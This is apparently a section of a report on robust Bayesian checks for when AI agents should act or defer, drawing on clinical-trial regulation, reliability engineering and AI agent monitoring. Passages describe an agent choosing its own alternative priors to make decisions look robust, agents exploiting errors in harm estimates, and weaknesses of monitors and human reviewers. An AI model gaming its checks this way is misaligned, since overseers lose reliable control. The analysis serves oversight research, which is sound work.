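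On this reading, the agent's beliefs are the set of all probability distributions that give each event at least the probability the mixture gives it. The Choquet integral, a way of averaging with non-additive probabilities, then equals the lowest expected utility over this set.

Suppose an agent assigns 60% to an outcome worth 1 and 30% to one worth 0.5, and leaves the remaining 10% unassigned. If the worst possible outcome is worth 0, the Choquet value is 0.75. If it is worth -1,000, the value is -99.25. Rescaling the known probabilities to add up to 1 would give 0.83 in both cases.

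When rewards are never negative and can be 0, the Choquet value equals the usual value for AIXI, because the worst continuation gives the same reward as death. Otherwise, treating missing probability as death or as ignorance can lead to different actions. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, one action always gives a reward of 1, while the other gives 2 half the time and otherwise ends the interaction. Rewards at successive steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking the safe action has value 1. If the missing probability means death, always taking the risky action has value 2/3. If it means ignorance, the worst continuation still gives 1 per step, because no lower reward exists in this environment. The risky policy then has value 4/3, so an agent that assumes the worst continuation prefers it.

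Ebtekar and Cohen count missing rewards as 0 but mention that they could use -L instead, which would also give a Choquet integral. The theory does not determine which value to use. Wyeth and Hutter caution that treating missing probability as ignorance "does not inherently justify pessimism", and suggest that a well-founded way of rescaling the probabilities might be better. A designer chooses to assume the worst case for safety, and what that case is depends on which outcomes the designer allows.

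### If the truth or the mentor fails

All of these safety guarantees assume that the true hypothesis has positive prior weight. Bengio and colleagues give an example of what can happen when it doesn't. Suppose harm occurs half the time, but the agent considers only two theories, on which it occurs 10% or 90% of the time. The posterior swings between the two theories forever, at times putting almost all its weight on one or the other. With α = 0.01, the guardrail discards the 90% theory whenever there have been at least three more harmless outcomes than harmful ones. Its estimate of the chance of harm is then 10%, when the true chance is 50%.

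The agents with mentors also need the mentors to be safe. The theorems show only that the agent won't be the first to cause an event, so once a mentor has caused a disaster, they no longer rule out the agent causing the same kind. A mentor who is careful when working alone may still make mistakes after taking over from the agent, such as when an engineer has to finish a database migration that the agent began. Ebtekar and Cohen recognise this problem, since each mentor inherits the results of other policies' actions.

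In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that, in general, an algorithm is almost certain to cause a catastrophe unless it keeps asking a mentor for help. They also give an algorithm for cases where the agent can learn the mentor's policy from examples. As the task gets longer, this algorithm's rate of asking and its regret both approach zero.

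In this setting, regret measures how much less likely the agent is than the mentor to avoid catastrophe over the whole task. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explains that total regret has to shrink, not just the average per step, because the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole task is the product of its chances at each step. If the mentor never causes a catastrophe and the agent has a 99.9% chance of avoiding one at each step, the agent has only a 37% chance of avoiding one over 1,000 steps.

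### When the posterior is only approximate

The guarantees also require an accurate posterior, but a real system would use a trained approximation. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, studies how errors in such an approximation affect decisions to defer. Let b be the largest error in the probability of any course of events, over all the policies the agent might follow. An agent with an approximate model makes the same decision as the ideal agent if the ideal value is further from the threshold than

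(L + 1)b + ζ

where ζ is the error from imperfect planning. With L = 1,000 and b = 0.1%, this margin is about 1. The highest possible value is 1 and the Golden Handcuffs threshold is -1, so an error of 0.2% is enough to remove any guarantee that the agent will act alone when it should. A designer can make sure that the agent defers whenever the ideal agent would by raising the threshold by (L + 1)b. With b = 0.2%, however, the agent would then always defer. The large penalty that makes Golden Handcuffs safe also makes it very sensitive to errors in prediction.

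A low average error can hide large errors in rare situations, as Li and Teng found for trained predictors. In Suwandi's example, an observation occurs once in 1,000 episodes. The next outcome is then certain, but the model treats it as a coin toss. The model's average error is 0.001 bits per episode, yet its estimate of the agent's value after the rare observation can be wrong by one half.

Planning makes this worse, because the agent looks for actions that its model rates highly. Suppose the agent makes 20 choices between two actions. One sequence of choices succeeds 25% of the time, but the model predicts 75%. Every other sequence succeeds 50% of the time, and the model predicts this correctly. Random training data would include the misjudged sequence about once in a million episodes, so the model's average error is less than a millionth of a bit, but the agent still chooses that sequence.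 Bengio and colleagues raise a related concern about guardrails, that an agent proposing actions might learn to exploit errors in the estimate of harm.

An approximate agent that defers at exactly the right times may still be unsafe when it doesn't defer. Suwandi's counterexample has two equally likely environments and two actions. In environment A the first action earns 1 and the second earns 0, and in environment B the rewards are reversed. An ideal planner values both actions at 0.5 and breaks the tie by choosing the first. An approximate planner slightly overestimates the second, say at 0.51, and chooses it. Both planners defer only if their best value is 0 or less, so neither defers. If the agent is in environment A and a reward of 0 counts as failure, the ideal planner always succeeds and the approximate planner always fails, however small its overestimate.

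Suwandi notes that the example does not refute the Golden Handcuffs theorems under their own assumptions. The ideal planner was also lucky, since it would have been the one to fail in environment B. Both planners took an action with a 50% chance of failure because their rule for deferring depended only on the average value. A retained-set guardrail with α below one half would have kept both environments and blocked both actions, since each is certain to fail in one of them. The agent would then have needed a safe third option, which the example does not include.

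## Existing practice in clinical trials and safety assessment

Drug regulators and safety engineers already have to decide how much to trust someone's prior. They work on narrower questions than a general-purpose agent does, and they have more time. Their methods show how prior sensitivity analysis works when a reviewer can require it.

### What the FDA asks of drug trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. Its *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) sets out what the agency expects of companies that base a trial's main conclusion on Bayesian methods. The FDA issued it in January 2026 as a non-binding draft, and *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods* (2026), an article in the trade newsletter Clinical Leader, still called it a draft in June.

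A company should fully specify and justify its prior in the trial protocol. If the prior borrows from earlier data, the FDA also wants the company to describe the sources it used and the ones it left out, include any evidence that the drug may not work, and explain how it avoided picking favourable studies. The company should report how strongly the prior influences the result, for example as an effective sample size, the number of patients whose data would carry the same amount of information. It should also plan analyses with other reasonable priors and include their results in the final report. In *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, Ji (2026) takes the main message to be that companies must justify their Bayesian designs, not merely that the FDA allows them.

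The FDA also separates the analysis prior, which the company will use on the real data, from design priors, which the company uses to simulate trials beforehand. In each simulation, the company draws the true effect from a design prior, which may be pessimistic, and analyses the resulting data with the analysis prior. The simulations show how often the trial would reach a wrong conclusion if the analysis prior were mistaken. A checker could test an agent the same way, by drawing outage rates from the designer's prior and letting the agent decide with its own prior.

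The usual criterion for success is Pr(d > a) > c, where d is the size of the drug's effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the required probability. The company fixes a and c in advance. But the draft has no rule for deciding which alternative priors are reasonable, or for what happens if one of them reverses the conclusion. The company and the FDA's reviewers have to settle both.

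### How borrowing can decide a trial

Most of the FDA's examples involve borrowed data. The main trial of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent *C. difficile* infection, used a Bayesian model that included data from an earlier trial, and the FDA approved the product in 2022. Supporting analyses for two diabetes drugs, empagliflozin and linagliptin, borrowed data from adult trials to estimate the drugs' effect in children. The reviewers accepted this because the underlying disease is similar in adults and children, although it progresses differently. They needed medical knowledge to judge this, because it could not be calculated from the trial data.

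An invented example shows how much a trial's conclusion can depend on the amount of borrowing from adult data. Suppose a drug improved a symptom score by 5 points in adults, with a standard error of 1. A small trial in children found an improvement of 1 point, with a standard error of 2. The trial succeeds if the probability that the drug helps children at all is at least 97.5%. The power prior, a method the FDA describes, gives each adult's data a fixed fraction of the weight given to each child's data.

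| Weight of an adult relative to a child | Probability that the drug helps children |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 25% | 98% |
| 100% | over 99.99% |

The conclusion changes at a weight of about 22%. With full borrowing, the trial would succeed even if the children had shown no improvement. The FDA warns that in this case the adult data would often overwhelm the paediatric results.

Other methods borrow less when the new data disagree with the old. A mixture prior could give 50% weight to a prior based on the adult trial and 50% to a vague one, and Bayes' rule would then adjust these weights using the children's data. The result depends on how vague the second prior is. If it is a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10 points, the probability that the drug helps children is 84%. With a standard deviation of 100 it is 96.9%, and with 1,000 it is 99.7%,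 so the trial succeeds. A vaguer prior spreads its probability over implausibly large effects and so gives less probability to the children's actual result, which makes Bayes' rule shift weight to the adult prior. A company could call all three vague priors uninformative, and a reviewer who varied only the 50% weight might not notice that the choice between them mattered.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

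Assessors of safety-critical software often have no earlier trial to draw on, and few could justify a complete prior for a failure rate. The licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s is an example. The reactor's emergency shutdown software was allowed at most 1 failure per 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. After a review of the whole plant's safety case, the regulators accepted 1 in 1,000 instead, partly because a simpler backup system could be relied on more heavily.

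Part of the reasoning at the time seems to have been that someone fairly confident in the stronger claim could treat the weaker one as certain. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, worked out when this is justified. In their method, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only beliefs they can defend, such as 99% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.1%, and then finds the worst prior that fits those beliefs. In the terms used earlier, this is a worst-case calculation over a quantile class with a single quantile.

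Let y be the claimed limit on the failure probability and x the doubt about that claim. The worst prior puts the confident part, 1 - x, exactly at y, and the doubtful part at certain failure. The probability that the system fails on its next demand is then

y(1 - x) + x = x + y - xy

With a claimed failure probability of y = 0.1% and a doubt of x = 1%, this is 1.099%. The doubt contributes a full percentage point, and the claim less than a tenth of one. Making the claim ten times stronger would barely lower the total unless the doubt shrank too. To support a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 in this way, an assessor would need 99.91% confidence that it is at most 1 in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues call the result too conservative to be useful on its own.

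A single success rules out certain failure and lowers the worst-case probability from 1.099% to 0.35%. After 50 successes it is 0.107%, but no number of successes can bring it below 0.1%, because the assessor has not specified how the probability is spread below that limit.

An assessor who thinks the software may have no faults at all can get a lower worst case. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, the assessor is 99% confident in a limit of 0.05%, and the worst case after 50 successes is 0.057%. If the assessor is also 90% confident that the software has no faults, the worst case falls to 0.012%. Bishop and colleagues think experts would find it easier to defend such a belief about a very simple program than to say how likely a complex one is to have a tiny failure rate.

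The software agent needs an outage rate below 1% to act. After 50 changes without an outage, an assessor who can defend an upper limit of 0.5% on that rate should let the agent act if they were more than about 53% confident in the limit before seeing the record. The assessor has to justify that confidence, but doesn't have to choose between the uniform and Jeffreys priors.

### Test miles for driverless cars

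*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses the method to calculate how far a driverless car must travel without a fatality before an assessor can be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. A classical calculation, which uses no prior, gives 275 million miles.

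Suppose the developers aimed for a car 100 times safer than human drivers, and the assessor has confidence C that they succeeded. Let p be the human fatality rate per mile and g the target rate. The worst prior puts the confident part at g and the rest just above p, the hardest place to tell from an acceptable rate. The number of fatality-free miles needed is then approximately

n = ln[19(1 - C)/C] / (p - g)

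where 19 is the odds that correspond to 95% confidence.

| Confidence in the design target before road testing | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

Zhao and colleagues give the figures for 10% and 90%, and the others follow from the formula. The last row is a concern because an assessor who starts with 95% confidence has already met the requirement, so the car would need no road testing. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the confidence on evidence such as simulations, or formal verification of a simple backup system that can stop the car. A reviewer would have to examine that evidence at least as closely as the driving record.

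Under this method, one fatality raises the total mileage needed by an assessor who started with 90% confidence from 69 million to about 1.6 billion miles. Under the worst prior, a car that meets its target is now almost perfect, so a fatality would be nearly impossible for it and is strong evidence that the car misses the target. How close to perfect the car can be depends on the lowest fatality rate assumed to be physically possible, which Zhao and colleagues set at one in 10¹⁵ miles. Raising this to one in 10¹² would reduce the requirement to about 0.9 billion miles, so the choice of the class of priors still matters even when the analyst always uses the worst prior in it.

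Software updates are a further problem. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, and the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse. The new version then needs another 19 million miles. At 80% confidence it needs 170 million, which is more than the old version needed, because the assessor had 90% confidence that the old version met its design target but has only 80% confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is stricter and accepts test results as support for a reliability claim only if the tests used the same version of the software.

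### Conservative choices that turn out optimistic

No prior is the worst for every question. The prior that puts 1% probability on certain failure gives the highest failure probability before any tests. If an assessor kept using it after one success, which rules out certain failure, the estimate would drop to 0.1%, when the true worst case is 0.35%. Zhao and colleagues show the same mistake with cars. The prior that gives the highest expected fatality rate can overstate the assessor's confidence that the rate is below some limit, and the reverse also happens.

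Leaving out detail can also make an assessment too optimistic. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that decides whether to overrule a car's planned manoeuvre. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. As long as it has no failures, whether the log distinguishes between the two types does not affect the assessment.

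After one failure, recording its type can greatly change the result. Suppose the log shows a false alarm, and the assessor has justified a belief only about the total failure rate. Under one prior that fits this belief, an accurate monitor can miss dangers but never raises false alarms, so the false alarm proves that the monitor is not accurate enough. The worst-case confidence drops to zero, and no number of later successes can restore it. If the log had recorded only that a failure occurred, the confidence would have recovered after enough successes. Ignoring the type of failure is therefore less cautious here, because it leaves the assessor more confident.

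It is hard to believe that one false alarm should reduce confidence to zero. This happens when the observed failure was impossible under the prior, and the brittleness results rely on the same kind of prior. Salako and Muhammad propose that the assessor also justify a minimum rate for each type of failure, even one as small as 10⁻¹⁵, so that confidence can recover. This is manageable with two types of failure, but a general-purpose agent can fail in ways that nobody has listed, and each new one would raise the problem again.

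### What carries over to general-purpose agents

The most useful practice to borrow from clinical trials is writing down the analysis before the data arrive. A trial protocol covers one drug and a few outcomes. An agent may make many kinds of decision in an hour, so its operator can write a separate protocol for each common kind. A protocol for routine software changes could state the defended limit on the outage rate, the evidence for it, the alternative limits to test and the number of clean changes required. The agent then only has to look up the answer, so justifying the prior does not delay individual decisions. An unfamiliar kind of decision has no protocol, and the agent should hand it over if waiting is safe.

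The statistics apply less well to agents. Zhao and colleagues treat every mile as an independent trial with the same risk. An agent's tasks change from week to week, and many copies of one model may share a fault, so 1,000 clean changes by 1,000 copies could provide much less evidence than 1,000 independent trials. Developers also replace models often, and each time someone has to judge how likely the new model is to be no worse. A better average benchmark score does not establish this for a rare kind of failure.

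It can also be hard to tell what counts as a failure. Salako and Muhammad point out that if a monitor makes a car brake and no accident follows, this does not show that braking was necessary. Assessors have to use recorded data to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise. The same problem arises when an agent hands a change to a person who rejects it, because nobody finds out whether the change would have caused an outage. Engineers can sometimes run a rejected software change on a copy of the system, but they can't do this for a message to a customer or a negotiation with another company.

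Engineering standards for cars and aircraft software also set how much evidence a given level of risk requires. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, found no such standard for the most advanced AI systems. They examined part of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. This part was meant to show that an AI model could not give much help to cyberattackers, and all seven of its components had to hold. If the components were independent, an assessor would need 99.3% confidence in each to be 95% confident in all seven. With 100 such components, the assessor would need 99.95% confidence in each. Several separate arguments for the same claim might lower these requirements.

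Even 95% confidence would be weak support where the possible harm is severe. Bishop and colleagues' formula gives a worst-case probability of harm of at least 5% when a 5% doubt is left unexplained, however strong the claim is. Test results can quickly lower that figure for a shutdown system that engineers can run thousands of times, but not for a catastrophe that nobody can safely reproduce in a test.

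Barrett and colleagues also tried a version of the Delphi method, a structured way of combining expert judgements, in which language models act as the experts who supply the probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce and inspect, but it does not make them accurate. If the models giving the estimates were trained much like the model under assessment, they may share the prior that the assessor is trying to test.

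## Cost, workload and independence of the check at scale

Drug regulators can spend months on one trial, but an agent may make 100,000 decisions a day. Checking that many takes a lot of computation and review, and the result is only useful if someone other than the agent controls the check.

### Computing the alternatives

Suppose a decision depends on 20 uncertain inputs and the checker wants to try three priors for each. At a minute per run, varying one input at a time takes 60 runs, or an hour. Trying every combination takes 3²⁰ runs (about 3.5 billion), or about 6,600 years.

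Testing one input at a time takes fewer runs but can miss a fragile decision. With a Beta(1, 199) prior for the rate of recorded outages and 50 clean changes, the software agent's posterior mean is 0.4%. Changing the prior to Beta(1, 99) raises the estimate to 0.67%, and so does assuming that the monitor catches only 60% of outages. The agent should act if only one of these changes applies, but if both do, the estimated outage rate is 1.11% and it should hand over. Testing every pair of inputs would find this problem in at most 1,710 runs, but it would miss problems that appear only when three inputs change at once.

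Repeating the whole calculation under each prior, called refitting, is the most reliable method because its accuracy doesn't depend on how close each new prior is to the old one. Reweighting existing samples takes much less computation, but it becomes unreliable when many priors change together. Suppose the checker has 10,000 draws from a posterior with independent, normally distributed unknowns, and each new prior shifts its unknown by 0.3 standard deviations. If one prior changes, the reweighted draws are equivalent to about 9,100 ordinary ones. If 20 change, they are equivalent to about 1,650, and if 100 change, about one. The size of the model matters less than the number of priors changed, so reweighting can still test a single prior in a model with thousands of unknowns. Kallioinen and colleagues limit how much power-scaling changes the prior so that reweighting stays reliable.

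Computing the derivatives takes only one covariance per alternative, but adding them up ignores interactions between changes. In the example, each change alone adds 0.27 percentage points. Adding both to 0.4% gives 0.93%, so the checker would wrongly conclude that the agent should act. With twenty inputs, 190 pairs could interact.

A trained neural network can replace most of the runs. Elsemüller, Olischläger and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity-Aware Amortized Bayesian Inference*, trained networks on simulated data sets, each generated with a randomly chosen prior or likelihood, and gave the networks these choices as extra inputs. Once the networks are trained, an analyst can change the prior or likelihood and get the new posterior almost at once. In one experiment, they applied 20 networks to 8,100 variations of the prior and data, which gave 162,000 posteriors. *BayesFlow 2* (2026) describes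 a software package that supports this method. Ko and Domke (2026), in *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, trained a single network that takes a description of the model as input, so it can handle different priors, likelihoods and numbers of unknowns. It returns a normal approximation to the posterior, which may fit badly when the unknown is the rate of a rare outage.

At 100,000 evaluations a second, a network could evaluate all 3.5 billion combinations in under ten hours. But a million training simulations would cover at most 0.03% of them, so nearly every answer would be an interpolation. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) compared networks of this general kind with long simulations of the correct Bayesian answer. The networks came very close on average, but they did worse on data sets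 of sizes rare in training, and some error remained even in larger models. A sensitivity analysis looks for the most extreme answer, so it is likely to select answers affected by such errors.

Elsemüller and colleagues suggest training several networks and comparing their estimates. If the estimates agree on simulated data but disagree on the real data, the real data probably differ from anything in the simulations. But Hülskamp and colleagues show that disagreement reveals only the part of the error that averaging the networks would remove. For example, if the correct posterior mean is 2% and three networks give 0.4%, 0.5% and 0.6%, the estimates nearly agree, and all three would let the agent act.

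A sensible compromise is to screen every decision with a method that takes little computation, then refit the model for decisions near the threshold. The checker should also refit the model for a random sample of the decisions that passed, because otherwise it would find the screen's false alarms but never the decisions that the screen wrongly passed.

### Problems that stay hard

Reasoning with sets of probabilities remains difficult even with faster approximations. A credal network is a diagram of causes and effects in which each variable has a set of probabilities instead of a single one. The task is to find the lowest and highest probability of an event, such as an outage. Just 20 variables with two extreme distributions each give about a million combinations.

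*On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* (2013) proves that, if the variables are independent in the usual sense, this task is NP-hard even when the diagram is a tree and no variable has more than three values. NP-hard means that a fast method for every case would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to verify. The same paper gives a fast method for predictions in chain-like networks, and *Propositional and Relational Bayesian Networks Associated with Imprecise and Qualitative Probabilistic Assesments* (2012) identifies another easy case, in which every variable is yes-or-no and no two variables are connected by more than one path. An engineer who wants exact bounds for an agent could build its model in one of these forms, but would have to leave out some dependencies.

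Kosoy and Pathak's *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* studies when an agent can learn efficiently in settings like Kosoy's traffic-light example, where each hypothesis leaves part of the environment open. It gives an efficient method for the case where the possible actions and the possible outcomes each form a ball (a sphere with its interior), the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear constraints on the average outcome. The learner keeps a region of average outcomes it has seen so far and picks the action with the best worst case, treating outcomes outside the region as less of a threat. It repeats this action until the average outcome falls too far outside the region, then enlarges the region. The number of enlargements grows logarithmically with the number of rounds T, and total regret grows with about √T, which is nearly the best possible rate.

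Small changes to this case make the problem NP-hard, such as letting the outcome be a set of shares that add up to 1 (for example, how outages divide between servers) or defining the available actions by linear inequalities. Restricting each of twenty settings to a range takes only 40 inequalities, but the resulting shape has about a million corners. In these cases, finding the best action is hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example where learning the hypothesis is hard, although finding the best action is easy once it is known.

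The software agent avoids these problems because it has only two actions, and a short list of actions is easy to check. An agent that sets hundreds of linked parameters would need approximations, which can miss the worst prior.

### Models that output sets of probabilities

Some researchers build the set of probabilities into the model. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes two classifiers, Cre-INN and CreDE, that do this. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, apply the idea to language models. They train five adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, on top of one fixed model. The adapters differ in their training settings and data samples. The lower and upper probabilities of each possible answer are the lowest and highest that any adapter gives it.

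The model commits to an answer only if that answer's lower probability is above the upper probability of every other answer. Otherwise it returns all the remaining answers. On multiple-choice questions it committed 73–91% of the time, with an accuracy of 89–98%. When Manchingal and colleagues replaced the passage that a set of open-ended questions referred to, the commitment rate fell from 31–48% to 4–8%.

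This sensitivity analysis varies the last stage of training but leaves the original model fixed. Manchingal and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the shared model can remain even when every adapter agrees. They also found that the intervals were least reliable when the model was most confident, because using five adapters slightly overstates agreement. That is a problem for decisions where one error is much worse than the other. Their version of the rule for such decisions sets a threshold from the stakes, and for the software agent the lower bound on the probability that a change is safe would have to be at least 99%.

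Running five adapters takes five times as much compute as running one model. Agreement among them is not evidence that an action is harmless. The adapters usually agreed more on harmful requests than on ordinary ones, because safety training had taught all of them to refuse.

### Reviewers' time

If the check flags 1% of 100,000 daily decisions and each flagged decision takes ten minutes to review, the reviews take about 167 hours a day. That requires 28 reviewers, each reviewing for six hours.

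Human reviewers may not review well. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks with an AI agent and approved its commands. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while an automated check caught 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on systems they cared about. A ten-minute review is also very different from a quick prompt. Still, the decline over a session is a reason to be cautious about sending reviewers a long queue.

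People seem to look harder at larger questions. In ordinary use, they approve 97% of single requests but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents. (Plans may also deserve rejection more often.)

Triaging decisions by stakes and reversibility can shorten the review queue. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command) and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, 800 of the 100,000 decisions would be irreversible. Even if the check flagged 10% of those, reviewing the 80 flagged decisions would take about 13 hours a day.

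| Flagged decision | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Reversible, small possible loss | Let it go ahead, and review a random sample |
| Reversible, large possible loss | Let it go ahead if someone is ready to undo it, and review it the same day |
| Irreversible, small possible loss | Review it together with similar decisions |
| Irreversible, large possible loss | Hold it for a reviewer, unless waiting is worse |

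The 0.8% figure has weaknesses. Claude itself classified the actions, mostly without people looking at the underlying data. Steps that are each reversible can also be irreversible together, as when an agent deletes both copies of a database.

### False alarms and misses

A more sensitive check catches more bad decisions and raises more false alarms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both rates from an earlier test of its automated check. A fast first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first flags. The table applies these error rates to 100,000 actions, assuming that 100 are harmful and that people review everything flagged.

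| Filter | False alarms | Misses | Harmless actions flagged | Harmful actions missed | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | about 8,500 | 7 | 1,430 hours |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 400 | 17 | 80 hours |

Using only the first stage catches about ten more harmful actions, but takes roughly 130 extra hours of review for each one caught. That might be worthwhile to save a customer database, but not to prevent a broken test page. The miss rates come from only 52 real cases, so the true value of the 17% rate could easily be 10% or 30%.

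Prior sensitivity analysis has the same trade-off, controlled by the size of the class of priors. For the software agent with the Jeffreys prior, raising the contamination from 5% to 20% flags the decisions to act after 75 and 100 clean changes as well as the one after 50. A designer should choose the percentage according to how serious the errors would be. If it depends instead on how many reviewers are free, the check will weaken as the agent makes more decisions.

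### Assumptions that many decisions share

Triage can let through many small decisions that all depend on one doubtful assumption. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 software changes a day and tests each one on a copy of the live system. If the copy is accurate, the outage rate is 0.4% and each change is worth 0.6. If the copy is inaccurate, the rate is 4% and each change is worth -3. The agent assigns a 5% probability to the copy being inaccurate, so each change is worth 0.42 on average. Handing the decisions over would be better only if that probability were above about 17%, so every change would pass a check that considered probabilities up to 10%.

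If the losses add up, the day's work as a whole passes too. But if the copy is inaccurate, the agent will cause about 400 outages in a day instead of 40, all for the same reason. If more than 100 outages in a day would overwhelm the engineers and cost a further 100,000, the day's changes are worth -800 on average, even though each of them passed.

Evaluating decisions one by one also undervalues information. Knowing whether the copy is accurate is worth 0.15 for a single change, too little to justify paying 100 to find out, but at least 1,500 for a day's changes.

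The remedy is to check the policy as well as the decisions. The operator records which assumptions each kind of decision relies on, changes one assumption for all of them at once, and adds up the effect. Checking the policy also takes less computing time. Running 60 tests on each of 100,000 daily decisions takes 6 million runs a day, while running them on a policy takes 60 runs each time the policy or the evidence changes. Reviewers get fewer and larger questions, which they may be better at answering. However, the record will not include assumptions that nobody has noticed.

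### Who runs the check

An agent that chooses its own alternative priors can make almost any decision look robust. After 50 clean changes, it could test Beta(0.5, 0.5), Beta(0.4, 0.4) and Beta(0.3, 0.3) and truthfully report that all three favour acting. It might do this to get its way, or because the only alternatives it thought of resembled its own prior. A reviewer who saw only the result could not tell which. If the operator had listed the priors to test beforehand and included the uniform prior, the decision would have failed the check.

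The operator should fix the alternative priors, the losses and the threshold before the agent starts work, and hide some of the priors from the agent so that it cannot prepare for them. The agent may suggest more priors, because an extra prior can only widen the range of results, but it should not be able to remove any. It also should not influence whether an action counts as reversible, or whether ten linked steps count as one decision or ten.

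Anthropic's automated check is an example of this separation. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to get an action approved. Adding the agent's messages and the output of its tools made the check worse at catching unauthorised actions. Without them, however, the check sometimes cannot determine where the agent got a piece of information. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

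The checker still has to ask the agent for its beliefs, and should ask for them as numerical probabilities. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models assign higher probabilities than people do to expressions such as "unlikely". If a model means the same thing by these words when it writes them as when it reads them, people will underestimate the risks it describes. The paper also found that models that gave consistent answers were not necessarily well calibrated.

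An agent's behaviour can reveal what its self-report leaves out. For example, Yang found that agents drew different conclusions from the same data when it was labelled differently. But behaviour alone cannot separate the agent's prior from its losses, so a checker needs both behaviour and self-report. Agreement between the two is reassuring only if the agent could not tell which decisions the checker would examine.

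A second AI model can do much of this work, but only if its errors differ from the agent's. Suppose the agent and the checker each overlook 10% of fragile decisions. If their errors are independent, both overlook 1% of these decisions. If they share a blind spot covering 8% of them, both overlook just over 8%, and adding more checkers with the same blind spot will hardly lower that figure.

### Does greater capability help?

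More capable models make the computation easier. The regret of Kosoy and Pathak's own method grew as T^(2/3), and GPT-6 Astra reduced this to √T. Capable models can also propose alternatives that people would miss and search for the worst prior in a class. Reviewers don't have to trust the model for all of this, because they can verify some upper bounds on the posterior mean themselves.

If each yes-or-no input doubles the number of combinations, a machine a thousand times faster can handle only ten more inputs. In their bounds on harm, Bengio and colleagues assume enough computing power to approximate the posterior over theories, and a more capable agent will consider more theories.

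Judging which priors are defensible is harder. An engineer can judge whether an outage rate of 3% is plausible for a routine change. If an agent acts on a theory of the system that no engineer understands, a program can still calculate the posterior range, but nobody can say which alternative priors belong in the class. People also supervise complex work less closely. On Anthropic's public interface, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that this is partly because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

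Reviewers can sometimes test a theory they cannot follow. Suppose an agent claims to know from the code which changes will cause outages. The reviewers could give it 500 old changes whose results it has never seen and ask which five failed. The chance of guessing all five is about one in 255 billion, so success would justify giving the theory much more weight for changes of that kind. An unprecedented action has no old cases to test against, so the reviewers would have to decide how much weight to give a theory they can neither follow nor test.
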